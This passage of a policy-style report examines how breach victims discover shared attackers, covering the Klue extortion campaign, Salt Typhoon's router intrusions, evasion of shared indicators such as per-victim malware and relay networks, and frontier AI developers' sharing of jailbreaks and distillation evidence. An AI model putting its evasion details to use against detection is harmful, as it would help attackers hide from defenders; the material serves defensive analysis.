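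On 16 June several current and former Huntress employees received an email with the subject line "top secret email". It gave the company 48 hours to get in touch. A second email followed 38 minutes later because the criminals had given the wrong contact details in the first. Huntress advised other Klue customers to check their spam folders for similar demands. A genuine ransom note can be mistaken for spam, as Microsoft's warnings were in 2023.

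To check the claim, Huntress obtained logs from Salesforce and from Gong, a service that records sales calls, and searched them for four addresses that Klue had published. Huntress needed Klue's evidence because three of the four addresses had no history of malicious activity and would otherwise have looked harmless. The logs showed that the thieves had taken business contacts, price quotes and sales messages from Salesforce, but only information about Huntress's own staff from Gong. Klue had suspended connections to nine services, and Huntress warned that some vendors provide such logs only on request.

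Shared indicators can also be wrong. Microsoft published addresses connected with the campaign, then withdrew two of them after discovering that they belonged to a researcher studying the attack. A company that found either address in its logs could have wrongly concluded that the thieves had been there.

Huntress's investigation also found what it believes is another victim. The extortion emails came from the real mail servers of Global Retail Brands, an Australian seller of home goods. Huntress concluded that the criminals had taken over those servers, and gave the Australian Cyber Security Centre the information needed to warn the company. Global Retail Brands didn't need a connection to Klue or Salesforce to be affected, so neither company's customer list would have led to it, but the emails received by another victim did.

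Sector bodies helped spread Huntress's account. RH-ISAC's *Icarus Threat Group Claims Salesforce Data Theft in Klue Supply Chain Breach* gave retailers and hotel companies a timeline that follows Huntress's almost word for word. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* told US brokerage firms how to check for exposure. Klue had been updating its customers privately. Its chief executive, Jason Smith, published an account on 19 June, after security companies had begun publishing theirs, according to Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (2026).

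On 22 June Icarus published data from Huntress and several other companies. Two days later a separate party named nearly 200 companies that it said had dealt with Icarus, a claim that Huntress could not verify. Criminals' claims were also an early source of names in a campaign against Microsoft Azure customers that August. *Fortune 500 Companies Hit in Azure Data Theft Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a thief claimed to have millions of records from companies including McDonald's and Vodafone. A thief may exaggerate, and may leave out a victim that has paid.

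### How the victims learned

The table counts days from the first known access or theft in each campaign, so a company the thieves reached later waited less time than the table shows.

| | Snowflake, 2024 | Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Klue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to detect it | Mandiant, from stolen records | Not public | Klue |
| Evidence that identified victims | Addresses and program names in Snowflake's logs | Use of Drift's tokens in Salesforce's logs | Klue's list of addresses, searched for in each service's logs |
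| Days to the first broad warning | At least 38 | 12 to the website notice; 15 until Cloudflare heard | 2, without naming the victims |
| Victims who learned only from extortion | Unknown; up to ten received demands | None known | Unknown; Huntress got a demand three days after the general alert |

Warnings came sooner in each successive campaign, but three cases do not establish a trend, and the type of theft explains part of the difference. The thieves in the Snowflake campaign used passwords from many unrelated malware infections, so somebody had to notice that the victims were all Snowflake customers. In the Drift and Klue campaigns, the supplier could revoke every token as soon as it found the intruder. Revoking the tokens stopped the thefts but did not show customers whether they had already lost data.

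Espionage would probably have taken longer to discover. A spy who quietly used one stolen token and kept the results private would have left entries in the same logs, but might not have given anyone a reason to search them.

### Suppliers that AI developers share

AI developers often buy analytics, login services and other software from the same outside companies as their competitors. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse visits to its website for API customers. OpenAI said the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. The attacker did not get into OpenAI's own systems or take model weights, passwords or conversations with its models.

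Mixpanel found the intruder around 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on the 25th. OpenAI told its users the next day. Mixpanel said it had contacted every affected customer itself, so the warnings came from the supplier, as they had with Drift. There is no public sign that OpenAI's announcement led another AI developer to discover a breach.

A cluster of supplier breaches followed in the autumn of 2026. WorkOS, which handles logins for other companies' software, disclosed a hack, as did Northflank and Trigger.dev, which run software for developers (Arghire, 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*). Hackers had been stealing access tokens for AI models so that they could use the models at someone else's expense. Such a token lets a thief send requests to a model on the model developer's servers, but not download the weights.

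Open-source software is another shared dependency. In November 2026 an attacker used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to plant a program that steals secrets from the automated systems that build and test code. It ran in at least 1,806 code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). Such secrets can include keys to a company's cloud systems. GitHub's records can show where the program ran, but if the thief uses a stolen key elsewhere, the evidence will be in the logs of the system it opens.

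## Salt Typhoon in the telecommunications carriers, 2024 to 2026

Chinese state spies, whom security companies call Salt Typhoon, got into the networks of American telecommunications carriers. Each carrier runs its own equipment and keeps its own records, so nobody could search all the carriers' logs at once, as a cloud platform can with its customers' logs. The campaign is the closest precedent for one state attacking a few large companies that compete with one another.

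The Wall Street Journal revealed the campaign in October 2024. According to MeriTalk, the Journal reported that Salt Typhoon may have reached the systems that AT&T, Verizon and Lumen maintain for court-approved wiretaps. A foreign spy service that can read those systems may learn which of its own agents the FBI is watching. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports that a senior FBI official later said the group's aims were "much broader" and the wiretap systems were only one of several targets. The group also stole a large number of call records, which show whom customers contacted, when and from where. According to CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks*, it reportedly also hacked the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

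### How the group used routers

The group worked mainly through routers, which pass traffic between networks. The fullest technical description is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies found that the group got in through publicly known flaws, one dating from 2018, and had not seen it use any previously unknown ones.

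From a compromised router, the group could copy passing traffic, including the messages administrators send to log in to other routers. Some of those messages contained passwords that were easy to recover, so access to one router could lead to access to many more. The group also moved between companies over the direct links carriers use to exchange traffic. It could send stolen data out over the same links, since carriers may place few limits on what a partner's network sends them.

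Victims had little evidence to work with. The group cleared logs or switched logging off, and it ran tools in a part of the router that nobody monitored closely. Some of its methods made its commands appear in the logs under the carrier's own addresses, so a search for the attackers' addresses would have missed those commands.

### The order of discovery

Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, gave an account of the discovery in January 2025, in a talk and in a post, CISA's *Strengthening America’s Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats*:

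1. CISA's staff found the intruders on US government networks. They took the activity for a separate campaign and gave it a different name.
2. Private companies, which Easterly did not identify, supplied tips.
3. With this evidence and court orders, law enforcement obtained copies of servers that the attackers had rented.
4. The copies showed how far the campaign reached, and the government notified known and suspected victims.

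Google's engineers had reportedly found the other victims of Operation Aurora in much the same way, by looking inside an attacker's machine, but unlike the government, they risked prosecution by doing so.

Easterly did not date the first sighting. The FBI says it began investigating in late spring or early summer 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reports that officials said the campaign began up to two years before December 2024, and the joint advisory later traced the group's worldwide operations back to at least 2021. Easterly's post promotes CISA's services, so it may give the agency's role more weight than the FBI or the companies would.

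The post does not name the victims that the government notified, so it is unclear which carriers first learned of the intruders from an outsider and whether any had already found them.

### T-Mobile's search and what it found later

T-Mobile's security chief, Jeff Simon, told Cybersecurity Dive in December 2024 that the company began receiving intelligence about Salt Typhoon that summer and searched its network for the group's known techniques. It found nothing. The company's partners checked their own data for signs of stolen information leaving T-Mobile's network and also found nothing.

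A few months later, T-Mobile's routine monitoring picked up odd activity on some of its routers. The intruders had been active for less than ten days and had tried to reach less than one percent of its router infrastructure. T-Mobile traced the activity to another carrier whose lines carried T-Mobile's traffic. To cut the connection, Simon and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and severed the cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

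Simon said the intruders had taken advantage of how networks ordinarily communicate, rather than exploiting a software flaw. He withheld further details from reporters so that the attackers would not learn what T-Mobile had noticed, but said the company had shared the technique with the government and other carriers. T-Mobile described it publicly in November 2026. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) reports that the intruders had impersonated a trusted router at the edge of T-Mobile's network.

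The search may have found nothing because there was nothing to find, since the later intruders had only just arrived. Its failure therefore does not show that the summer's intelligence was useless. T-Mobile also differs from the carriers where investigators had learned the techniques. It operates only in the United States, has few landlines and runs newer equipment, so methods that worked elsewhere may not have suited its network. The intruders were caught by monitoring that did not depend on knowing their habits in advance.

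T-Mobile could not say in 2024 whether the attackers belonged to Salt Typhoon. In its 2026 report, the company attributes the attempt to the group, but TeleSemana notes that the report lacks the technical detail an outsider would need to verify the attribution or the extent of the intrusion.

The episode also pointed to a second victim. In *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (Simon, 2024), T-Mobile said it believed the other carrier's network was compromised and might still be. T-Mobile did not name the carrier or say whether the carrier already knew about the compromise.

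### What the joint advisory gave defenders to search for

In August 2025, 23 agencies from 13 countries issued the joint advisory, labeled CLEAR. It includes both conventional indicators and traces left by the group's habits.

| What to look for | Where | Why the search might fail |
|---|---|---|
| About 90 IP addresses that the group used between August 2021 and June 2025 | Traffic logs | The logs may have expired, and the group has probably abandoned some addresses |
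| Hashes of four file-transfer programs | Files on servers and network equipment | A slightly changed copy has a different hash |
| Text patterns found inside two of those programs | The same files | The group may have rewritten the program |
| Remote-login services on high port numbers ending in 22 | Router settings and traffic | The numbers vary between intrusions |
| Recordings of traffic with names such as "mycap" or "tac.pcap" | Command logs and router storage | The group can rename or delete them |
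| Unexplained tunnels to other carriers, or one router logging in to another | Router settings and traffic | The carrier has to know which connections are legitimate |

Administrators normally log in to a router remotely through port 22. The group often opened another port for remote login, such as 22122, which standard monitoring might not cover. Because this was a habit, a carrier can search for every port that fits the pattern, even if the group used a new server and a new program to attack it.

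The agencies also advised carriers to compare each router's current settings with the last version the company approved. This does not require old logs, because an unauthorised setting from 2022 might still be in place. The comparison fails if the attackers have restored the approved settings, which the agencies say they sometimes do.

The agencies often did not know how the group first got into its victims' networks. They called this "a critical information gap" and asked victims to send them details. They thanked nine security and technology teams by name, including Cisco, Microsoft and PwC, which had helped expose Cloud Hopper. They named no carriers, but the "additional industry partners" they also thanked may include some.

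The advisory came more than a year after the FBI began investigating, though T-Mobile's search shows that carriers had some of the information earlier. The agencies warn that when one victim acts against the group, the group may hide its access to other victims more carefully. The group often broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had noticed it. An early public warning could have helped some victims find the intruders but made the intruders harder to find in other victims' networks.

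### How the number of known victims grew

In an October 2024 letter, the House Homeland Security Committee (2024) named AT&T, Verizon and Lumen as targets, based on press reports. By January 2025, nine American carriers were known victims, and ID Tech reported breaches at 80 other telecommunications firms. The joint advisory contains no total, but when it came out the FBI put the number at 200 or more US companies, according to a TechCrunch headline linked in Сизов's (2026) *T-Mobile перерізав кабель, що дало можливість вигнати китайських хакерів зі своєї мережі*.

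| Date | Known victims | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 3 | Carriers named in press reports |
| December 2024 | At least 8, then at least 9 | US telecommunications companies |
| January 2025 | 9 and 80 | US carriers and other telecommunications firms |
| August 2025 | At least 200 | US companies |
| August 2026 | Hundreds | Phone companies, internet companies and data-centre operators |

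Much of the growth comes from counting more kinds of company. The number of major American carriers has hardly changed. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) still gave it as "at least nine" in November 2026. The list of named companies has grown, however, and by August 2026 included the satellite company Viasat and the network operators Charter and Windstream, according to SC Media.

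ID Tech also reports that several hundred organisations received warnings. As with Google's and Microsoft's warnings, this is not a count of intrusions. A news report quoted in Techdirt's *Salt Typhoon Hack Keeps Getting Worse* said it was unclear whether the government's various tallies of confirmed and potential victims matched.

### Reasons not to look, and reasons not to tell

The same news report made the more serious allegation that outside lawyers had told incident-response staff at two major American carriers not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon. The claim comes from one unnamed person and identifies neither carrier, so it is weak evidence. Techdirt attributes the instruction to fear of liability and government oversight. A company that looks may find stolen customer records and then have to tell regulators and customers.

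Cross-victim correlation depends on the recipient being willing to search. If the allegation is true, even perfect indicators and full logs would have made no difference at the two carriers. Their failure to report an intruder would not be evidence that there was none.

CISA also withheld a report from the public for four years and resisted pressure from Congress to publish it, Gallagher found. The June 2022 report, which CISA had commissioned, found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecommunications networks. It became public through a lawsuit. CISA did brief Senator Ron Wyden's office on the findings in 2023. Wyden argues that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards on phone companies and prevent the hacks.

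That is possible but hard to establish. One of the weaknesses the report described was SS7, an old system that phone networks use to communicate with each other. A former official told Gallagher that the group used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but this official and another said it was not how the group got in. The report also described only weaknesses, so a carrier could not have learned from it that someone had already broken in.

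Carriers and officials gave different impressions of whether the intruders had gone. On 3 December 2024 officials confirmed that the group still had access to American networks, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). CISA said it was "impossible" to predict when the carriers would fully remove the group, partly because the group had entered each network differently, the National Law Review reports. By the end of that month Verizon said it had secured its network, according to another TechCrunch headline that Сизов links to. T-Mobile said it saw no attackers in its systems, though Simon added that this could change the next day.

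These statements may not conflict, because a carrier could have removed the group in the weeks after the officials spoke. But Simon also pointed out that when an intruder has been in a network for years, it is very hard to work out how it got in, and therefore to be confident that it has gone. In August 2025, the agencies still did not know many of the entry routes. Outsiders have no way to check whether a carrier is right when it says its network is clean.

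In August 2026, a House inquiry reported that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This is a lead, not proof that the carrier took part, because traffic can cross a network without its owner's help.

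The Cyber Safety Review Board might have settled some of these questions. Biometric Update reports that the Department of Homeland Security had confirmed the board would lead an investigation. But the department disbanded the board in January 2025, before it finished the investigation. The board's report on Storm-0558 had established who discovered that intrusion and when Microsoft told each victim. The public has no comparable account of what each carrier knew.

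### What the carriers learned from one another

The carriers benefited somewhat from each other's breaches. Months before the campaign became public, T-Mobile knew which techniques to search for, and when it later encountered a new one, it passed that on. But no carrier is publicly known to have found an intruder because another carrier sent it evidence. In the clearest case of one carrier's compromise being discovered at another, T-Mobile needed no shared information because the attackers came through a cable that joined the two companies, a connection that competitors in most industries don't have.

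The discovery that revealed the wider campaign came from outside the industry. CISA had found the group on government networks, and investigators obtained copies of the attackers' servers through police powers that no carrier had. If the group had attacked only carriers and used separate servers for each, the investigators would have lost both advantages.

The small number of carriers should have made them easier to warn, since an agency that found the group at two could telephone the rest in a day. It also made each carrier's cooperation more important. Two major carriers that refused to look for Salt Typhoon could have left a large part of the campaign undiscovered, whereas two retailers that ignored a bulletin in 2014 would have made little difference to what investigators knew about Backoff. T-Mobile has since described itself as a founding member of the C2 ISAC, but membership does not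 oblige a company's lawyers to let its staff search for intruders.

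## Why shared indicators reveal less than they used to, 2013 to 2026

In February 2013 Mandiant published a report on APT1, a Chinese espionage group, with a long list of the group's domain names. Defenders began searching their networks for the domains. David Bianco, a security specialist, thought they were neglecting better material in the report, which also described the traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools. His blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranked traces by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders can recognise and block them.

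| Trace, from hardest to easiest to change | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| Techniques | Learn new ways of working, or give up |
| Tools | Find or write another program and learn to use it |
| Artifacts, the distinctive marks a tool leaves on a network or computer | Work out what gave the tool away and rebuild or reconfigure it |
| Domain names | Register and host a new one, which can take a day or two to work everywhere |
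| IP addresses | Switch to another, with very little effort |
| File hashes | Change a single bit of the file |

Bianco was writing about blocking attacks, but the ranking also applies to discovering past break-ins. Searching old logs can reveal a domain that the attacker has since dropped, but only if the attacker used that domain against more than one victim. Traces that are easy to change are also easy to make different for each victim. APT10 hampered later searches by replacing its tools after researchers exposed them, but an attacker who reuses nothing between victims defeats the first search too.

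### How little the feeds overlap

Companies often receive indicators in bulk, through feeds that their security software loads automatically. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. Over 97 percent of the addresses listed for botnets, malware servers, break-in attempts through software flaws, or spam appeared in only one feed. So did 88 percent of the addresses used to guess passwords and 73 percent of those used to scan the internet for weaknesses. The largest hash feed held 944,257 hashes, and almost none of them appeared in any other feed.

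Even combined, the nine scanning feeds missed most of the scanners detected by a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Ordinary users have no reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many of them in quick succession is probably a scanner. In three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses, of which the feeds listed 1.7 percent. Among scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds still listed only about a tenth.

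These feeds mostly track noisy, indiscriminate attacks. Companies worried about espionage can buy a more selective service, typically for $100,000 to $650,000 a year. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading vendors. The licences forbid subscribers to show the data to outsiders, so one of the researchers took an internship at a subscriber to analyse it.

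The researchers identified 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track and compared the indicators published for them from 2013 to 2018. On average, the vendors had 2.8 percent of the IP addresses, 4.0 percent of the domains and 2.5 percent of the hashes in common. Disagreement about which attacks belong to which group could explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the two feeds had only 44 indicators in common across all attackers in the last five months of 2018. When one vendor listed an indicator that the other already had, it did so more than a month later on average. A company that keeps logs for 90 days would lose the oldest third of them during a month's delay.

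The 14 customers whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed seemed unconcerned about gaps in coverage. They liked small, well-chosen feeds because these wasted less of their analysts' time on false alarms. One customer, at an oil and gas company, said that other companies in the sector "quite often" shared news before the paid vendors had it. This is only one person's impression, but it supports direct exchange between similar companies over buying a feed.

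The evidence that indicators have become less useful comes from investigators' cases, in which attackers have become more careful about reusing anything. Neither study shows such a decline. Li and colleagues repeated their comparison with data from 2016 and got much the same result, so the lists already missed most attacks in 2016.

### The US government's automated feed

In 2016 the US government began Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that automatically passes indicators between companies and agencies without naming the source. A 2025 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, gives the service's size for each year.

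| Year | Indicators and countermeasures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The volume collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency stopped supplying about nine million indicators. The Record reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns. The 2024 recovery also depended on one contributor, a private company that joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the total probably counts the same ones twice. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

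Participant numbers may exaggerate the decline because, as CyberScoop points out, some participants are ISACs that could represent hundreds of organisations. Inspectors general from several departments concluded in the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024, but they noted that the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not use the automated service to receive indicators.

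Recipients told CISA that they could handle the volume of indicators but struggled to pick out those relevant to their industry. Some had equipment that could hold only a limited number, and preferred smaller lists made for their sector. In response to earlier complaints about quality, CISA had already given each indicator a score so that recipients could filter out likely false alarms.

Sharing classified indicators worked no better. In 2023 CISA gave 2,315 classified indicators and countermeasures to a small group of infrastructure companies. It shared none in 2024 because it had decided that the successes did not justify the cost of the technology and staff.

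The inspector general counted indicators and participants, but those counts are a poor measure of how many intrusions the service revealed. Auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all from the private sector. The participants they interviewed found the service useful.

### How attackers avoid leaving a match

An attacker can defeat even a complete and timely feed by leaving different traces at each victim. The group behind the SolarWinds campaign set up separate servers for many of its victims. Microsoft found in January 2021 that the group had also prepared a different copy of its later-stage malware for each machine, with different file and folder names, so a file hash from one infected computer would not have matched the malware on another, even in the same organization.

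Attackers also hide their addresses behind relay networks, often built from hijacked home and small-office routers. The traffic passes through one of these routers before reaching the victim, so the victim's log shows the address of an innocent household or business. By the time another company searches for that address, the attacker may be using a different router.

According to Mandiant, several Chinese groups can use the same relay network, so a shared address may now show only that two attackers used the same relay. This weakens the kind of reasoning that PwC and BAE Systems used to link APT10's domains through shared addresses.

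An attacker who logs in with a real administrator's password and uses only the software already installed leaves no foreign file to hash.

### BRICKSTORM

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign that combined all of these methods. From March 2025, Mandiant investigated intrusions at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. It attributes them to UNC5221 and closely related groups, which it suspects of links to China. The intruders installed the BRICKSTORM backdoor mainly on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines, equipment that companies often leave out of their central logs.

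Mandiant never saw the attackers use the same copy of the malware or the same control domain at two victims. Some control servers ran on Cloudflare and Heroku, hosting services that many companies use legitimately. When the attackers read victims' email, they connected through commercial VPN services, and there was evidence that they also had a relay network of hijacked routers. Google published three file hashes with its report and warned readers that searching for them would probably find nothing.

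The attackers did much of the rest with the victims' own systems. They logged in to internal code repositories with valid passwords and downloaded the contents as ZIP files. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, someone uses an administrator account to copy a domain controller, a virtual machine that holds the network's encrypted passwords, at 3:37 a.m. and deletes the copy at 4:05. The attackers never switched such copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. In another log, someone creates an account at 6:45, uses it to install BRICKSTORM, and deletes the account at 6:58.

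The attackers stayed for an average of 393 days, longer than many victims' logs went back, so investigators often could not establish how they had got in. In several cases the attackers had also removed BRICKSTORM, and investigators found it only in old backups of the affected machines.

The attackers also watched for investigations. After one victim began its response, they installed a copy of BRICKSTORM that would not contact its control server until a date months away. Until then, even a search for the right domain in that company's network traffic could not have found that copy.

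### Searching for behaviour and code patterns

Although BRICKSTORM's victims had no hashes or domains to exchange, what investigators learned at one could still help another. Yoder and colleagues published a list of searches based on the attackers' habits, including these:

| What to look for | Why it is suspicious | Why the search may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An appliance contacting an internet address that its maker does not control | Appliances normally go online only to fetch updates or send crash reports | The company may not log the appliance's traffic |
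| An appliance logging in to Windows computers | Appliances rarely need to | Some VPN appliances and security scanners do so legitimately |
| Someone copying a sensitive virtual machine and soon deleting the copy | The attackers did this to steal passwords | Administrators also copy machines |
| One email session that uses several addresses far from the user's usual location | The attackers changed addresses as they read mail | The user may be travelling |

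A list lookup involves checking whether a particular domain or hash appears in the records. For a behavioural search, the recipient must know what is normal on its own network so that it can spot anything out of place in the records.

Firm B, the port operator in the invented case, needed only one employee and a DNS log to look up A's domain. To check its appliances for BRICKSTORM, B first has to list them all, including any that should have been removed years ago. It then needs a record of their successful connections, but its firewall logs only the ones it blocks. If B starts logging successful connections and finds 40 to unfamiliar addresses, someone who understands the equipment has to explain each one, and all 40 may be harmless. A small company may not employ such a person, and if it hires one for the job, it has to pay them even if there was no intruder.

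Code patterns are a compromise that takes less work. A YARA rule describes features of a file that are likely to survive when an attacker makes a new copy. One of Google's rules looks for Linux programs that contain at least eight of about 50 fragments of text, such as "WRITE_LOG=true" and the names of internal functions. A new copy has a new hash but may keep most of those fragments. The attackers scrambled the names in some copies, so another rule looks for signs of the scrambling, namely file paths made of four random-looking 20-letter words.

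Yoder and colleagues found such rules the most effective way to detect BRICKSTORM on appliances. Running them across a large network is difficult, but some backup systems can scan all their stored copies at once. By September 2025 Mandiant knew of "multiple customers" who had found BRICKSTORM this way. It did not say how many, or whether any of them already suspected a break-in. Still, these cases show that evidence from earlier victims can expose an attacker who reuses neither files nor domains. Backups also helped where logs had expired, because an old copy of a machine can preserve malware the attackers have since deleted.

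The joint advisory on Salt Typhoon takes the same approach, telling carriers to look for the group's unusual port numbers. A MITRE research center has tried to make this approach systematic. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) explains the center's method, first released in 2023, for designing searches that are harder for attackers to evade.

Shared lists of indicators still help in some cases. Huntress used four shared addresses to confirm the theft of its data in the Klue campaign of June 2026, and a distinctive program name helped identify the Salesloft Drift thief's activity in 2025. The thieves in both cases copied data from many companies in a few days and took less care to vary their traces. Lists fail most often against patient spies, who have the strongest reasons to keep a theft secret.

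### What AI changes

Attackers could always change a file's hash without AI, but AI could matter more near the top of Bianco's pyramid, where adapting required research, programming and learning to use new tools. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) describes a laboratory for evading detection that became known that June. The attackers used several AI agents to look for new techniques in security research, test malicious code against different security products and report the results.

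This is evidence of automated testing, but it does not establish that attackers already write new malware for each victim. Still, a group with such a laboratory could have its agents rewrite a program until a published YARA rule no longer matched it, then do the same for the next victim. Publishing a rule, unlike publishing an old domain, therefore gives attackers a way to test their next version. Sharing the rule privately would make that testing harder, but would leave out companies that nobody thought to include.

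GAO reports that defenders also use generative AI to search large amounts of network information quickly, which could make behavioural searches practical for companies with few analysts. The experts GAO consulted cautioned that no widely accepted criteria exist for judging how well generative AI performs in attack or defence, and several named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. With an AI tool, firm B might be able to explain its 40 connections in minutes, but only if it had recorded them and kept the records.

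## Sharing arrangements among frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

When an attacker reuses nothing from one breach to the next, victims have to tell one another how the intruder behaved and where it hid. This means describing their own networks, often to competitors. Since March 2025, several frontier developers have had an agreement to share such information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

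Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members fund it, and each has a seat on its board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue for the latest year as $3 million, which has to cover work on safety standards as well as information sharing. Four of the six board members the report lists worked in policy or public affairs, and none was a security chief. That may not matter much, because the Forum says its information exchange brings together the teams that work on technical defences.

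### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to define the agreement, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All six members signed. Sharing is voluntary and limited to three categories of information.

Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. The Forum's examples of threat information members might share include potential attackers, their methods and cyber-threat indicators. Capabilities of concern are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

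An attempt to steal weights counts as a threat under the agreement, because the thief needs unauthorised access to the model. The agreement covers the early stages of such an attack less clearly. The Forum describes it as dealing with threats "unique to frontier AI", but a spy who wants the weights will probably start with an attack that any company could face, such as one using a stolen password or a backdoor on a network appliance. The victim may not know for weeks whether the intruder wants the model or something else, such as payroll data. Other developers would benefit most from hearing about the backdoor during those weeks, but the victim could reasonably conclude that the agreement did not apply.

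In May 2026 the Forum published the nine purposes for which members may use one another's information. Five concern the models themselves: developing them safely, evaluating them, improving safeguards, doing safety research and writing internal policies. The other four are closer to ordinary security work:

- detecting threats, including with indicators of compromise and profiles of attackers
- detecting unauthorised access, misuse and odd behaviour
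- preparing for incidents
- finding weaknesses in the member's own systems

A developer that searched its own logs for another member's indicator would be well within these limits. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run large cloud platforms, and in the Snowflake and Storm-0558 cases the platform's own records revealed most of the victims. If Anthropic gave Microsoft an attacker's address through the Forum, Microsoft could presumably check its corporate network, but the nine purposes neither clearly allow nor forbid a search of its cloud customers' records. That search would cover far more potential victims.

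### Whether a member has to report its own breach

A member that finds an intruder may tell the others but has no known duty to do so. The Forum wrote in slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

It is harder to tell whether members expect each other to disclose their own breaches. The Forum has published descriptions of the agreement but not its text, and none of them lists a member's own breach as an example of what to share. The descriptions also set no deadline and don't say whether a member that finds a match must tell the company that supplied the clue. In the invented case, firm A found a second infected server only because firm B wrote back.

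The Forum's division between sharing and reporting could keep the worst breaches out of the exchange. The Forum recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and minor incidents, and formal reports to an authority for incidents that meet a defined threshold. The theft of a model's weights would surely meet any sensible threshold. The developer could still tell its peers, but the Forum warns that fear of penalties, lawsuits and lost advantage quickly discourages sharing, and the developer's lawyers might decide that a report to the government was enough. The other developers would then depend on the government to pass the evidence on.

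### What members have shared

Before the agreement, the Forum had tried sharing information on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The fullest account of what followed is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026. The Forum said that members had successfully shared information covered by the agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said they had also used the agreement to develop guidance and tests for prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum added that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, and promised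 further updates over the coming months. The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, contains no later update on sharing.

Members may well have exchanged indicators, which fall under the threats category. But the Forum has given no figures for any category, and no public account describes a developer finding an intruder because another member shared evidence through the Forum. Such a success might have stayed confidential, as with the financial sector's center. Still, the examples the Forum chose are mostly about how people misuse models rather than who has broken into the companies.

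Jailbreaks are easier to share than information about network breaches. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's, so the recipient can test it the same day. The sender only has to admit that its model misbehaved, which happens to every developer and is much less awkward than admitting that a foreign spy has spent months in its network.

### The joint effort against distillation

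The best-documented cooperation concerns distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service.

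In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Accused developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says connected the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Synchronised requests, shared payment methods, and data attached to requests that led to particular researchers |
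| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Data attached to requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Data attached to requests, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

A single request meant to help copy a model looks harmless. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which thousands of honest customers might also want. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that all the common methods have legitimate uses. The copying becomes apparent when tens of thousands of similar requests, spread over many accounts, target the same narrow ability.

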